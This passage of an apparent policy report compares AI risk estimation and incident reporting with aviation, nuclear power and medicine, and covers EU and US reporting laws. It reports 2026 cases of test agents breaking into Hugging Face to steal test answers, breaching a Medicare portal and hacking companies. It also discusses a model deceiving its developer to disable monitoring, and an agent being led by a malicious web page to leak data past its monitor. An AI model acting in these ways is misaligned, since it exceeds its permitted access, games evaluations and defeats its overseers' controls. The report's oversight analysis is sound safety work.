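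Under existing practices, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic efforts, their estimates were above 10 per cent for the first three risks in the table, environmental harm (12 per cent), and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent), and above 5 per cent for all the others. They considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and placed most responsibility on developers of general-purpose models and on governments, regulators and standards bodies.

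Adding these percentages does not give the chance of at least one catastrophe. For 18 unrelated risks, each with a 10 per cent chance, that figure would be 85 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁸), but these risks overlap heavily. For example, an AI-designed weapon could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined probability, and the experts' figures imply only that it is at least 21.5 per cent, the highest figure for any single risk.

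#### How far to trust the ratings

The experts know about AI risks but have no proven record of predicting them. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records did. People who answer a survey about AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues. The experts rated only the risks in their own fields. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk, and about 79 per cent of all the experts came from Europe or North America.

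Saeri and colleagues report that the results are within a factor of ten of estimates from forecasting platforms. This gives the results only limited support, because a factor of ten is the difference between a 20 per cent chance and a 2 per cent one. The range around each result, such as 17 to 26 per cent for dangerous capabilities, shows only how much the average might change with a different group of similar experts, who could all be wrong in the same direction.

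The scale itself may have raised some of the figures. Its catastrophic level pairs $100 billion with a million deaths, which implies $100,000 per death, a hundredth of the usual rate in the Harm Severity Levels. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some risks already cost more than that each year. If an expert added up losses over time, a kind of fraud that costs a steady $20 billion a year would still reach $100 billion in five years. The change also left losses between $10 billion and $100 billion without a level.

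The levels cover ranges of very different sizes. An attack that kills 150 people and a war that kills 900,000 are both "severe". Every step counts equally in the average, so moving ten points from minor to substantial harm raises it as much as moving ten points from severe to catastrophic.

The ranking also depends on what the experts are asked. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked 20th by severity. The study is therefore better evidence of what specialists fear and how much they think ordinary precautions would help than of how often catastrophes will happen.

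### A quantity, a rate or a judgement

| Scale | When people apply it | What they need to know | Are near misses included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| INES | After an event | Radiation released, damage to barriers, safety layers left | Yes, up to level 3 |
| Aviation classes | Before an aircraft enters service | Effects and failure rates | Yes, as possible failures |
| Medication errors | After an error | What happened to the patient | Yes, categories A and B |
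| Harm Severity Levels | Usually before any harm | Judgement, with data where available | No |
| Delphi scale | Before any harm | Judgement | No |

Neither AI scale has a class for an event that nearly caused serious harm. The attack on a software project during the UK AI Security Institute's test of July 2026 did little damage, so it would fall below the first Harm Severity Level and rate as negligible on the Delphi scale. A nuclear assessor would instead count how many layers of protection had failed and how many remained. AI developers could adopt this criterion without any data on deaths or costs.

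INES gives an event the highest of its several ratings. This rule would be less useful for AI, because harm that builds up across several categories, such as the harm from Grok's images, may never score highly in any one of them.

### Can an AI model have a probability target?

When regulators limit failures per flight hour, they know roughly what happens in a flight hour. An airliner takes off, cruises and lands within limits that its makers have tested. A general-purpose model may write a birthday poem for one user and answer a question about chemotherapy for the next, so its failure rate per request depends on what users ask. Suppose it makes a dangerous mistake in one of every million ordinary requests but one of every thousand about drug doses. If 0.1 per cent of requests concern doses, the overall rate is about two in a million. If hospitals adopt the model and that share rises to 1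 per cent, the same model's rate rises to about 11 in a million.

The number of failures a target allows also depends on how much a system is used. If the chance of a failure is one in a billion per flight hour, an airline fleet that flies 50 million hours a year would have one about every 20 years on average. With the same chance of failure per conversation, a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day would average one every ten days.

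Testing cannot establish such a low rate directly. To be 95 per cent confident that failures occur less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need about three billion hours of operation without a failure, or more than 340,000 years on a single machine. They instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for a neural network, which has no separate components with known failure rates. Developers keep modifying their models, and a model may reach its goal in a way that nobody foresaw. Tests reveal only the failures that testers manage to provoke. For example, the share of runs in which agents attacked outsiders during the institute's test is weak evidence of how the same models would behave in an office.

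Supporters of quantitative targets accept most of these points but still want numbers. Wisakanto and colleagues propose likelihood bands, most of them a factor of ten wide, instead of exact probabilities. They would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than a precise answer to a narrower one. Assessors break a scenario into steps and estimate the likelihood of each. They might estimate a 20 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous ability, a 5 per cent chance that someone then misuses it, and a 5 per cent chance that the misuse kills thousands of people. Multiplying these gives one in 2,000, which corresponds to a risk level of 4 on the proposed scale from 0 to 9. If all three estimates were three times too low, the true figure would be about one in 74 and the level would be 6. The result is sensitive to such errors, but critics can see and dispute each estimate.

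A rough number can also be enough for a decision. The US Bureau of Reclamation treats a yearly chance of failure above one in 10,000 as a reason to make a dam safer. Saeri and colleagues say a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk frameworks. That is about 2 per cent a year, or some 200 times the Bureau's threshold. Even if the experts had overestimated the risk a hundredfold, it would still be above that threshold.

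Wheatley and colleagues report that almost all studies of past nuclear accidents have found the industry's own probability estimates far too low. Defenders of the industry's method reply that many of those estimates covered only normal operation or faults that began inside the plant, so the errors came from what the assessors left out. AI assessors are at greater risk of similar omissions, because they have many more possible uses to consider and far fewer past accidents to learn from.

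*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests a compromise in which a company first decides how much risk is acceptable, uses that to set limits on what its models may be able to do without stronger safeguards, and then relies mainly on those limits in daily decisions. The company could test a model's abilities directly instead of estimating a tiny probability before every release. But to set the limits, it would have to estimate how many people might try to misuse such a model and how many would succeed, which it cannot learn from testing the model alone.

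## Incident reporting in safety-critical sectors and in AI

A company that sets limits on its models' abilities still needs to know how people misuse them and how often the safeguards fail. Reports of what goes wrong in real use can supply some of this information. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have collected such reports for decades. To prevent further harm, people have to notice a problem, report it to a body that can compare it with similar cases, and then change a rule, a design or a procedure.

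### Aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood the air traffic controller's clearance. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

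The crash itself led to a formal investigation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, sets the rules for such investigations in Annex 13 to its founding convention. The country where an accident happens must investigate it and notify the countries responsible for the aircraft's registration, operation, design and manufacture, which may send their own representatives. Investigators must issue a preliminary report within 30 days and should finish the final one within a year if possible. An investigation's only purpose is to prevent further accidents, and the Annex expressly rules out assigning blame.

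In the United States, the independent National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but cannot change rules. It sends recommendations to the regulator, the FAA, which must answer within 90 days but may refuse them. Within weeks of the TWA crash, before the board had issued its report, the FAA ordered large airliners to carry a device that sounds an alarm when the plane is too close to the ground.

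Near misses like United's needed a different channel, because accident investigations did not cover them. The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, has collected the reports instead. A pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude, for example, can send NASA a form. Analysts read it, may telephone the pilot for details, and remove anything that could identify the people involved before adding the report to a public database. If the danger looks urgent, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

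Pilots have a personal incentive to report their mistakes. If the FAA learns of a reported mistake in some other way, it can still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence. To qualify, the pilot must have filed the report within ten days and have had no recorded violation in the previous five years. The immunity does not cover deliberate acts, crimes or accidents.

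Barnett and Reig Torra (2024) estimate that an airline passenger's risk of death fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a roughly 39-fold improvement. It is hard to tell how much of this came from incident reporting, because airlines also gained more reliable engines, better simulators and automatic collision warnings over the same decades, and no group of airlines went without reporting for comparison. Cases in which investigators found a cause and regulators removed it are good evidence that investigation works. There is much less evidence on how many lives confidential reports have saved. NASA receives around 100,000 of them a year, but warns that they cannot show how common any problem is, because reporting is voluntary.

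### Nuclear power

American nuclear operators must report many conditions that harmed nobody. For example, they must report a common-cause failure, in which a single cause disables two independent trains of the same safety system, even if the plant never needed either train. Operators have an hour to tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that they have declared an emergency, four or eight hours to report various other events, and 60 days to send a detailed written report.

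The Browns Ferry fire of 1975 is the best-known example of an event with almost no victims that still led to a new rule. Burning cables knocked out the emergency cooling for one reactor, and operators used a pump meant for another purpose to keep the core covered with water. Nobody was seriously hurt, and no dangerous release of radiation followed. A later NRC analysis nevertheless estimated that such a fire had about a one in five chance of damaging the reactor core. Workers had already put out smaller fires started by candles, but nobody had banned the candles.

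An NRC review group reported on the fire in 1976, and in November 1980 the commission issued binding fire rules. Where one fire could reach both trains of equipment needed to shut a reactor down, the plant had to protect one of them in one of three ways:

- a barrier that can withstand fire for three hours;
- a gap of 20 feet with nothing flammable in it, plus fire detectors and automatic extinguishers;
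- a one-hour barrier, plus detectors and automatic extinguishers.

The rules came more than five years after the fire, and problems with fire protection remained. In 1992 the NRC warned that Thermo-Lag, a material many plants had installed as a fire barrier, had failed tests.

Incident reports can also be ignored. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misled by their instruments cut back the emergency cooling. They found the fault after about 20 minutes, and the reactor was undamaged because it was running at low power. An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, wrote memos urging the company to send new instructions to other plants of the same design, but it never did. In March 1979 the same sequence began at Three Mile Island, where operators took more than two hours to isolate the valve, too late to save the core. The nuclear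 industry then set up an institute to share operating experience, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission created an office to analyse reports.

For each serious report, the NRC now estimates how likely the event was to end in core damage. It calls an event with a chance of at least one in 1,000 a significant precursor. These were fairly common in the 1970s, and the last dates from 2002. As in aviation, training and equipment improved at the same time, so reporting cannot account for the whole decline. The two valve failures are stronger evidence that reporting helps, because information that might have prevented the Three Mile Island accident existed 18 months beforehand, though nobody can be sure that the operators would have followed the new instructions.

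### Medicine

A nurse in an English hospital finds that a patient who needs oxygen is breathing ordinary air, because a colleague attached the tube to the wrong one of two similar wall outlets. The nurse reports this in the hospital's system, which sends the report to a national database. A single report looks like one person's carelessness, but by 2016 national safety staff had found more than 200 in about three years, and they told hospitals to cover the air outlets and remove their fittings when not in use. The mistake kept happening, and in 2021 hospitals received a second alert telling them to remove the fittings permanently and use other equipment wherever they could.

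Medical devices have a separate system. An American hospital has ten working days to report a death that a device may have caused. Manufacturers usually have 30 days, or five working days if the danger requires urgent action.

Most harm never enters these databases. Sari and colleagues (2007) compared an English hospital's incident reports with a review of the medical notes for about 1,000 admissions. The two methods together found 324 incidents, of which 270 appeared only in the notes, 21 only in the reports and 33 in both. Staff had therefore reported 33 of the 303 incidents that the reviewers found, or 11 per cent. If staff reported the same share of all incidents, the 54 they reported came from a total of about 496 (54 × 303 ÷ 33), and both methods missed about 170 of these. The true number may be higher, because the two methods tend to detect the same kinds of incident.

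Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies of drug side effects and found that a median of 94 per cent went unreported. In 2012, inspectors at the US health department found that hospital staff had reported only 14 per cent of the harm to a sample of Medicare patients, often because they did not consider it reportable.

Reports also lack a denominator, the number of patients who could have been harmed. Registries supply it by recording every operation. Data from the joint replacement registry for England and Wales showed that about one in eight patients with a type of DePuy metal hip needed another operation within five years, and the company recalled it in 2010. Surgeons who each saw a handful of failures could not have worked out that rate from their own patients.

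Researchers have studied the effects of incident reporting more directly in medicine than in the other two sectors. Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey (2015) reviewed 43 studies of incident-reporting systems and found some evidence that reports led hospitals to change how they worked, but little evidence that patients came to less harm as a result. Edmondson's study of medication errors suggested that the number of reports cannot show whether reporting reduces harm.

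### What counts as an AI incident

How a reporting system defines an AI incident depends on the system's purpose. The OECD's definition, meant as a common benchmark for governments, requires that one of its listed harms has happened. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that volunteers and editors build mostly from news stories, accepts "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. Allegations are enough for a collection of press reports, but a regulator that can impose fines needs firmer evidence.

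The EU's AI Act does not define "incident" at all, as Sidhu and colleagues point out in their survey. It defines a *serious incident*, which must lead to one of four results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report four types of *critical safety incident*. Three require harm: death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, death or injury because a developer has lost control of a model, and any harm from a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, even if no harm results, provided the deception markedly increases catastrophic risk and did not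 happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

| Event | OECD | AI Incident Database | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse spots an AI tool's tenfold overdose in time | Hazard, not incident | Yes | No | No |
| Nobody spots it and the patient dies | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A hiring model illegally rejects carers | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it breaches fundamental-rights duties | No |
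| A model deceives its developer to disable monitoring, and nobody is hurt | Hazard, not incident | Probably, as near harm | No | Yes, if it meets the conditions above |

The European and Californian definitions barely overlap. A company that followed only SB 53 would report a dangerous deception but not a patient's death, and one that followed only the EU AI Act would do the reverse. The attack on a software project during the UK AI Security Institute's test in July 2026 would probably fall outside both definitions, because it hurt nobody and the model deceived an outsider. SB 53 covers only deception of the developer.

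### How soon companies must report

The EU sets incident-reporting deadlines by type of harm. Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to products classed as "high-risk", such as recruitment software. The Code of Practice (Future of Life Institute edition) applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk whose providers have signed it.

| Result | Article 73 | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
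| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental-rights duties | 15 days | 15 days |

These are the latest permitted dates. Article 73 also allows only two days for a "widespread infringement", a breach of EU law that harms people in several countries. SB 53 normally allows 15 days, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

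Under the Code, the reporting deadline runs from the moment the company becomes aware that its model was involved, so a developer that monitors its agents poorly can report an incident later. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to steal the answers to their test. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. If OpenAI found out on day 7, a five-day deadline would expire on day 12.

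The first report under the Code need only include the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response, while an analysis of the root cause can follow later. The company must update its report on an unresolved case at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it, but the Code sets no limit on how long a case may stay unresolved. Aviation's 12-month target for a final report runs from the accident, so investigators feel some pressure even when they have no answer.

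### Which duties are in force

As of July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. American states have since done the same. Fischer and Presta (2026) find in *AI Goes Off Script* that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report when their agents break out of a test environment.

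| Law | Who must report | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | In practice, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | From January 2027, within 72 hours |
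| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | From January 2027, within 72 hours |

Article 55 sets no fixed number of days for reporting serious incidents. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, quotes it as requiring providers to report them "without undue delay". The Code's deadlines are one accepted way to meet that duty.

It is unclear when the reporting duty in Article 73 starts to apply. The online edition of the Act gives a start date of 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the rules that define high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. It did not postpone Article 73. In its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, nevertheless treats the duty as starting on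 the later dates. This reading is more sensible because the duty falls only on providers of high-risk systems, and no system is legally high-risk until the rules that define the class apply.

The July amendments also mean that a company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will generally report to the AI Office instead of a national authority. This should make it easier to notice when one model fails in several countries.

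New York and Illinois set shorter reporting deadlines than California but use essentially the same definition of a reportable incident. An earlier version of New York's law would have tied reporting to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

### What companies did in 2026

Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the states' definition, so companies have largely decided for themselves what to report and when. OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It waited a month to tell the government, then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its early findings before its own investigation finished. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory. Google told the public almost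 two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, which found the report insufficient and began to investigate. It is unclear whether the company had to report the attack. Nobody died, no critical infrastructure stopped, and the damage to property was arguably not serious. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding. By October the Office was also looking into Anthropic, and lawyers were disputing how far the Act reaches (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

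The company also filed a report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over. In a consultant's commentary, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) doubts that this event met the Act's definition either. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has disclosed when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was prompt. Hennis suggests that the Code made filing easier by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This is weaker protection than NASA's system gives pilots, because it does not promise a lighter penalty.

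Reporting more than the law requires is encouraging, but OpenAI's agents had already made headlines by the time of the report. Nobody outside the companies knows how many less publicised cases went unreported because they fell below the legal threshold.

### Near misses

Sidhu and colleagues find that no widely used system collects reports of near misses involving AI, although collecting them is a standard part of detecting hazards in other dangerous industries. The Act does not mention near misses, but the Code does. A company that has signed the Code must reassess its safety framework if near misses suggest that its risks are no longer acceptable, and must mention relevant near misses when it reports a serious incident. It does not have to send the AI Office a separate incident report about near misses if no serious incident has occurred.

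Regulators could copy the NRC and list conditions that a company must report even if no harm follows. For an AI agent, one condition might be that a single fault disabled two safeguards that were supposed to be independent. For example, if a malicious web page caused an agent to try to leak data and also caused the model checking the agent's work to miss the attempt, the company would have to report it even if a network block stopped the leak. Companies could apply this rule without guessing how bad the leak might have been.

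The usual objection to incident reporting is the workload. *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) relays a report by the news site Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic, with outside researchers, were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. If a regulator received 20,000 reports and spent an hour reading each, it would need about 12 full-time staff for a year. That workload is substantial but feasible. NASA handles five times as many reports by reading each one quickly and following up on only a few.

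### Counting a failure that repeats

The Hugging Face attack lasted two and a half days and involved about 17,600 automated actions. The agents also obtained login details for four other platforms. A database could record this as one incident, as five (one per platform) or as about 17,600 (one per action). Sidhu and colleagues do not settle which count to use.

How to count incidents may depend on what the count is for. Counting each failure makes sense when measuring how often safeguards fail. When deciding whether an investigation is worthwhile, it is better to group cases with the same cause, as the stress test by Gomez and colleagues showed with Grok's images. The Code allows some grouping by letting a company add similar serious incidents to its first report if they happen within the reporting period. A record could also give separate figures for events, affected people and affected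 products, so that later users could choose between them. Without a consistent counting rule, a yearly rise in "AI incidents" may only mean that editors have started to split cases they used to combine.

### Incidents that nobody detects

Companies find many incidents automatically. Fast filters check requests and answers in real time, slower models re-examine anything suspicious, and other programs search the logs later. But automatic detection is not enough on its own. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study of cloud services that run generative AI, in which people reported 38.3 per cent of incidents and automatic monitors found the rest. The study covered technical incidents, which often show up as errors or delays. Monitors probably do worse with harm that leaves no technical trace, such as bad advice that a user believes. The figure also excludes incidents that neither people nor monitors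 noticed.

An AI company could use a method like the hospital study's to estimate what share of harmful conversations its monitors catch. Reviewers would read a random sample of conversations without knowing which ones the monitors had flagged. If the reviewers found 60 harmful conversations and the monitors had flagged 24 of them, the monitors would be catching about 40 per cent.

Monitoring how people use AI models to detect incidents would require someone to read private conversations. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that watching individual requests intrudes on users' privacy far more than watching a company train a model. Removing names helps, but Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive details from supposedly anonymous data. Providers can also monitor only the models they run themselves. When people download a model and run it on their own computers,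 its developer may learn of an incident only from the news.

### How far the aviation comparison holds

The founders of the AI Incident Database took inspiration from aviation. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined all 962 incidents in the database as of March 2025, and 4,743 linked reports, and concluded that it has not worked in the same way as aviation databases. Those contain the findings of specialist investigators, while the AI database contains mostly press coverage, which rarely explains a failure in enough detail for an engineer to avoid repeating it.

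The editors have tried to fill this gap by asking developers and deployers for official responses, but only 5.8 per cent of new incidents have received one since they began. Richards and colleagues also found that companies were no more likely to respond when everyone knew who was responsible. There was some sign that harmed organisations received fuller responses, such as a formal investigation, while individual users got a blog post. Only 48 incidents had responses, and which incidents enter the database depends on press attention, so these patterns may not hold for AI incidents in general.

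One AI accident was investigated in the way aviation accidents are. In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and the NTSB investigated because it also covers road transport. It found that the car's software had detected the woman more than five seconds before the impact but repeatedly changed how it classified her. Uber had disabled the car's own emergency braking, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. Richards and colleagues cite a later study by Macrae (2022) that identified 24 sources of risk from reports on the crash. Most AI cases may therefore lack detail less because of the technology than because no investigator has the right to demand it.

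The spread of AI across industries is a harder problem for incident reporting. If the same model misread numbers in a hospital's dosing tool, a bank's loan software and a car's navigation system, three regulators would each see one odd failure in their own field. To prevent duplicate reports, the AI Act accepts those that companies already make under some other laws. For medical devices and various other products, Article 73 therefore requires a report only about breaches of fundamental rights. As a result, a death caused by a medical AI product may appear only in the device regulator's files, where nobody is looking for related failures in other industries.

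Aviation also keeps learning separate from punishment, at least formally. Annex 13 forbids investigators to assign blame, and NASA cannot punish a pilot. The EU's new duty to report AI incidents combines the two. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* lists both detecting risks early and ensuring accountability among the duty's aims. A company that expects its report to be used as evidence has reason to have lawyers write it. But the public may reasonably object to a system that never holds companies to account. Even in aviation, prosecutors and courts can still act after a crash, using their own evidence.

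In some respects AI incidents are easier to study than air crashes, because researchers can repeat them. They can restart a model from a saved point hundreds of times and change one fact at a time, as the UK AI Security Institute did after its July test. To do this they need the model, the logs and the original instructions. Article 73 will protect some of this evidence by requiring providers to tell the authorities before altering a system in ways that could affect the search for causes.

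### Proposals for a better system

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes an incident reporting system for the United States, based partly on its rules for aviation, nuclear power and dangerous biological research. Before releasing a frontier model, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument with evidence that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that argument. The company would have to report incidents to a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could coordinate emergency containment, get access to the model to find the cause, and require every relevant developer to make changes.

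Suppose the company claims that its model cannot help an untrained person break into a realistic computer network. An untrained student then uses the model to break into a university's test network, and staff stop the student before any data is lost. The company must report the event because it casts doubt on the claim, even though no one was harmed. The definition therefore covers near misses without requiring anyone to judge how close they came to causing harm.

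The weakness of Ortega's plan is that companies write their own claims. A vague claim is hard to weaken, so a company that promises little would have few incidents to report. The agency would therefore need the power to reject a poor safety case before release. The plan also covers only extreme threats to national security from models that the public can use. It would exclude biased hiring and most of the 2026 incidents that happened during testing, although Ortega notes that companies could write similar cases for internal use. Unlike the American aviation system, the plan lets one agency both investigate and order changes. This would be faster, but the agency might be slow to find fault with its own earlier orders.

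After the Hugging Face attack, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. OpenAI allowed METR to examine the attack and published its own technical report. This is the closest AI has come to an outside crash investigation, but METR needed OpenAI's agreement, whereas the NTSB can investigate a crash without the airline's permission.

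Sidhu and colleagues describe a proposal by Dixon and Frase, of Georgetown University, to combine compulsory reports from companies with voluntary ones from users, researchers and journalists, and to include near misses. Sidhu and colleagues add a standard template and guidelines for monitoring. They argue that companies must keep records before anything goes wrong, including what an agent did, what permissions it had and who approved changes to its safeguards. They also cite a framework by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) for investigating agents' failures. It covers the model's training, its tools and instructions, and its mistakes in reasoning, and specifies which logs an investigator needs for each.

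None of these fully replaces NASA's scheme, which lets individuals safely report their own mistakes. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter asked the AI Office for an anonymous channel for whistleblowers, and the Office opened one in November 2025. Whistleblowers usually accuse an employer of breaking the law, which may end their careers, so the channel is a poor fit for an engineer who left a test network open for an hour, then noticed and closed it. Under a NASA-style scheme, a body without power to punish could take that engineer's report, remove the names and warn other laboratories that use the same setup. Several companies made this mistake in 2026, and the scheme would cost little to try. If laboratories that received the warnings later left fewer networks open than laboratories that had not yet joined, that would be evidence that the scheme prevents mistakes, which aviation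 never collected for its own reporting.

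## Who oversees each level

A warning prevents harm only if it reaches someone with the power to act on it. In dangerous industries, people at several levels share that power, from workers and companies up to national regulators and international bodies. By late 2026, AI had overseers at most of these levels. However, the people who know most about a model usually cannot stop its developer, and officials with the power to do so rely on the developer for much of their information.

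### Limits pass down, information passes up

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes how the layers should work together. Legislators pass laws, regulators turn the laws into rules for particular workplaces, companies turn the rules into policies, managers turn the policies into plans, and staff do the work. Each layer limits what the one below may do. Work logs, incident reports and accident analyses should travel back up, so that each layer can see whether its limits are holding. Rasmussen treats the chain as a control system, and warns that no control system will "perform better than its measuring channel".

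Managers constantly want to cut costs and staff want to save effort, so work tends to drift towards the limits of what is safe. Extra safeguards can hide this drift, because dropping one has no visible effect while the others still work. Before the *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized, different people had decided the ship's design, harbours, cargo, passenger numbers and timetable, and none of them could see how these decisions combined. Rasmussen concludes that if one immediate cause of such an accident had been removed, another would very likely have set it off later.

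Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, builds on this work. In her account, accidents happen when some layer sets no limit, communicates it badly or fails to enforce it. She lists four things that any controller needs, whether it is a machine, a manager or a government agency:

1. a goal;
2. the ability to affect the system;
3. a model of how the system works;
4. a way to find out what state the system is in.

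A regulator, like a thermostat, needs four things: a safety standard (the target temperature), enforcement powers (the switch), an up-to-date understanding of the product (the simple rule linking the target to the switch) and reliable reports (the thermometer).

Leveson also separates the chain that controls a product's development from the one that controls its use. The manufacturer has to tell users how it assumed they would use the product, and users have to report back when their use changes. Engineers who analysed the hazards of early pacemakers assumed the patient would be an adult lying quietly in a doctor's office while the device was programmed. Doctors later implanted pacemakers in children, so the analysis no longer held.

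### The layers in aviation, nuclear power and medicine

An airline must run a *safety management system*, a set of procedures for finding hazards, deciding what to do about them and checking that the changes worked. If pilots report that they often approach one airport too fast, the airline might change its procedure and then use flight data to see whether the fast approaches stop. One named executive is accountable for the system. The national regulator licenses airlines and pilots, approves aircraft designs and can ground a fleet. Above it, the International Civil Aviation Organization has audited countries since 1999 to see whether they have adequate laws and enough trained inspectors. It cannot ground airlines, but countries can close their airspace to airlines from other countries with weak oversight. The European Union barred every Indonesian airline in 2007 and lifted the last of the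 bans in 2018.

The company that holds a nuclear plant's licence is responsible for the plant's safety. The American regulator, the NRC, also permanently keeps inspectors at the plants. They can go anywhere on the site, may not own shares in the companies they oversee, and normally move on within seven years so they do not grow too close to the staff.

American operators also inspect one another. After the Three Mile Island accident, they founded an institute that sends teams, including staff from other plants, to review each plant about every two years. The reviews are confidential, which encourages people to speak openly. The institute cannot close a plant, and it criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The NRC ordered that plant to shut down in 1987 after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The International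 Atomic Energy Agency has even less power over safety, since its experts review plants and regulators only when a government invites them.

Medicine divides the work by what each body can judge. A licensing board decides who may practise, a hospital decides which procedures each doctor may perform there, and a regulator decides which devices may go on sale. The US Food and Drug Administration sorts devices into three classes:

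- Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, carry little risk, and most need no review before sale.
- Class II devices, such as infusion pumps, usually need evidence that they are about as safe and effective as a product already on sale.
- Class III devices, such as pacemakers, usually need clinical evidence of their own.

Regulators can miss a dangerous change when they assess a new device by comparing it with older products. The metal hip implant that DePuy recalled in 2010 had reached the American market through such a comparison, without a clinical trial of its own. A device's class also depends on the use its maker intends, so a general-purpose chatbot whose developer makes no medical claims will normally fall outside the scheme, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

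### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two almost new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air gave false readings, and a program called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Boeing had added MCAS because larger engines changed how the plane handled.

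#### One sensor

The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS acted on only one at a time. The FAA's review of the aircraft (2022) lists the reliance on a single sensor first among the safety issues, ahead of the program's repeated commands and the force it could apply. Boeing's redesigned software compares both sensors and stops MCAS from acting if they disagree.

In 2015, a Boeing employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The employee was an *authorised representative*, one of the Boeing staff who check designs on behalf of the FAA.

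#### Delegated certification

Most aviation regulators delegate some of their checks to manufacturers' staff, who know the designs best. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, concludes that even extensive delegation need not make aircraft unsafe if the regulator stays closely involved. The FAA did not stay closely involved with the 737 MAX. Its office overseeing Boeing had too few specialists, and some of the office's engineers had limited knowledge of key parts of the aircraft.

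The representatives worked for the company whose designs they were checking. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The rules for modified aircraft made matters worse. Because the MAX was the twelfth variant of a 1967 design, the FAA had to reassess only the changed parts and the areas they affected. The review team found that this approach worked for individual changes but missed their combined effects.

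#### Information that did not travel upward

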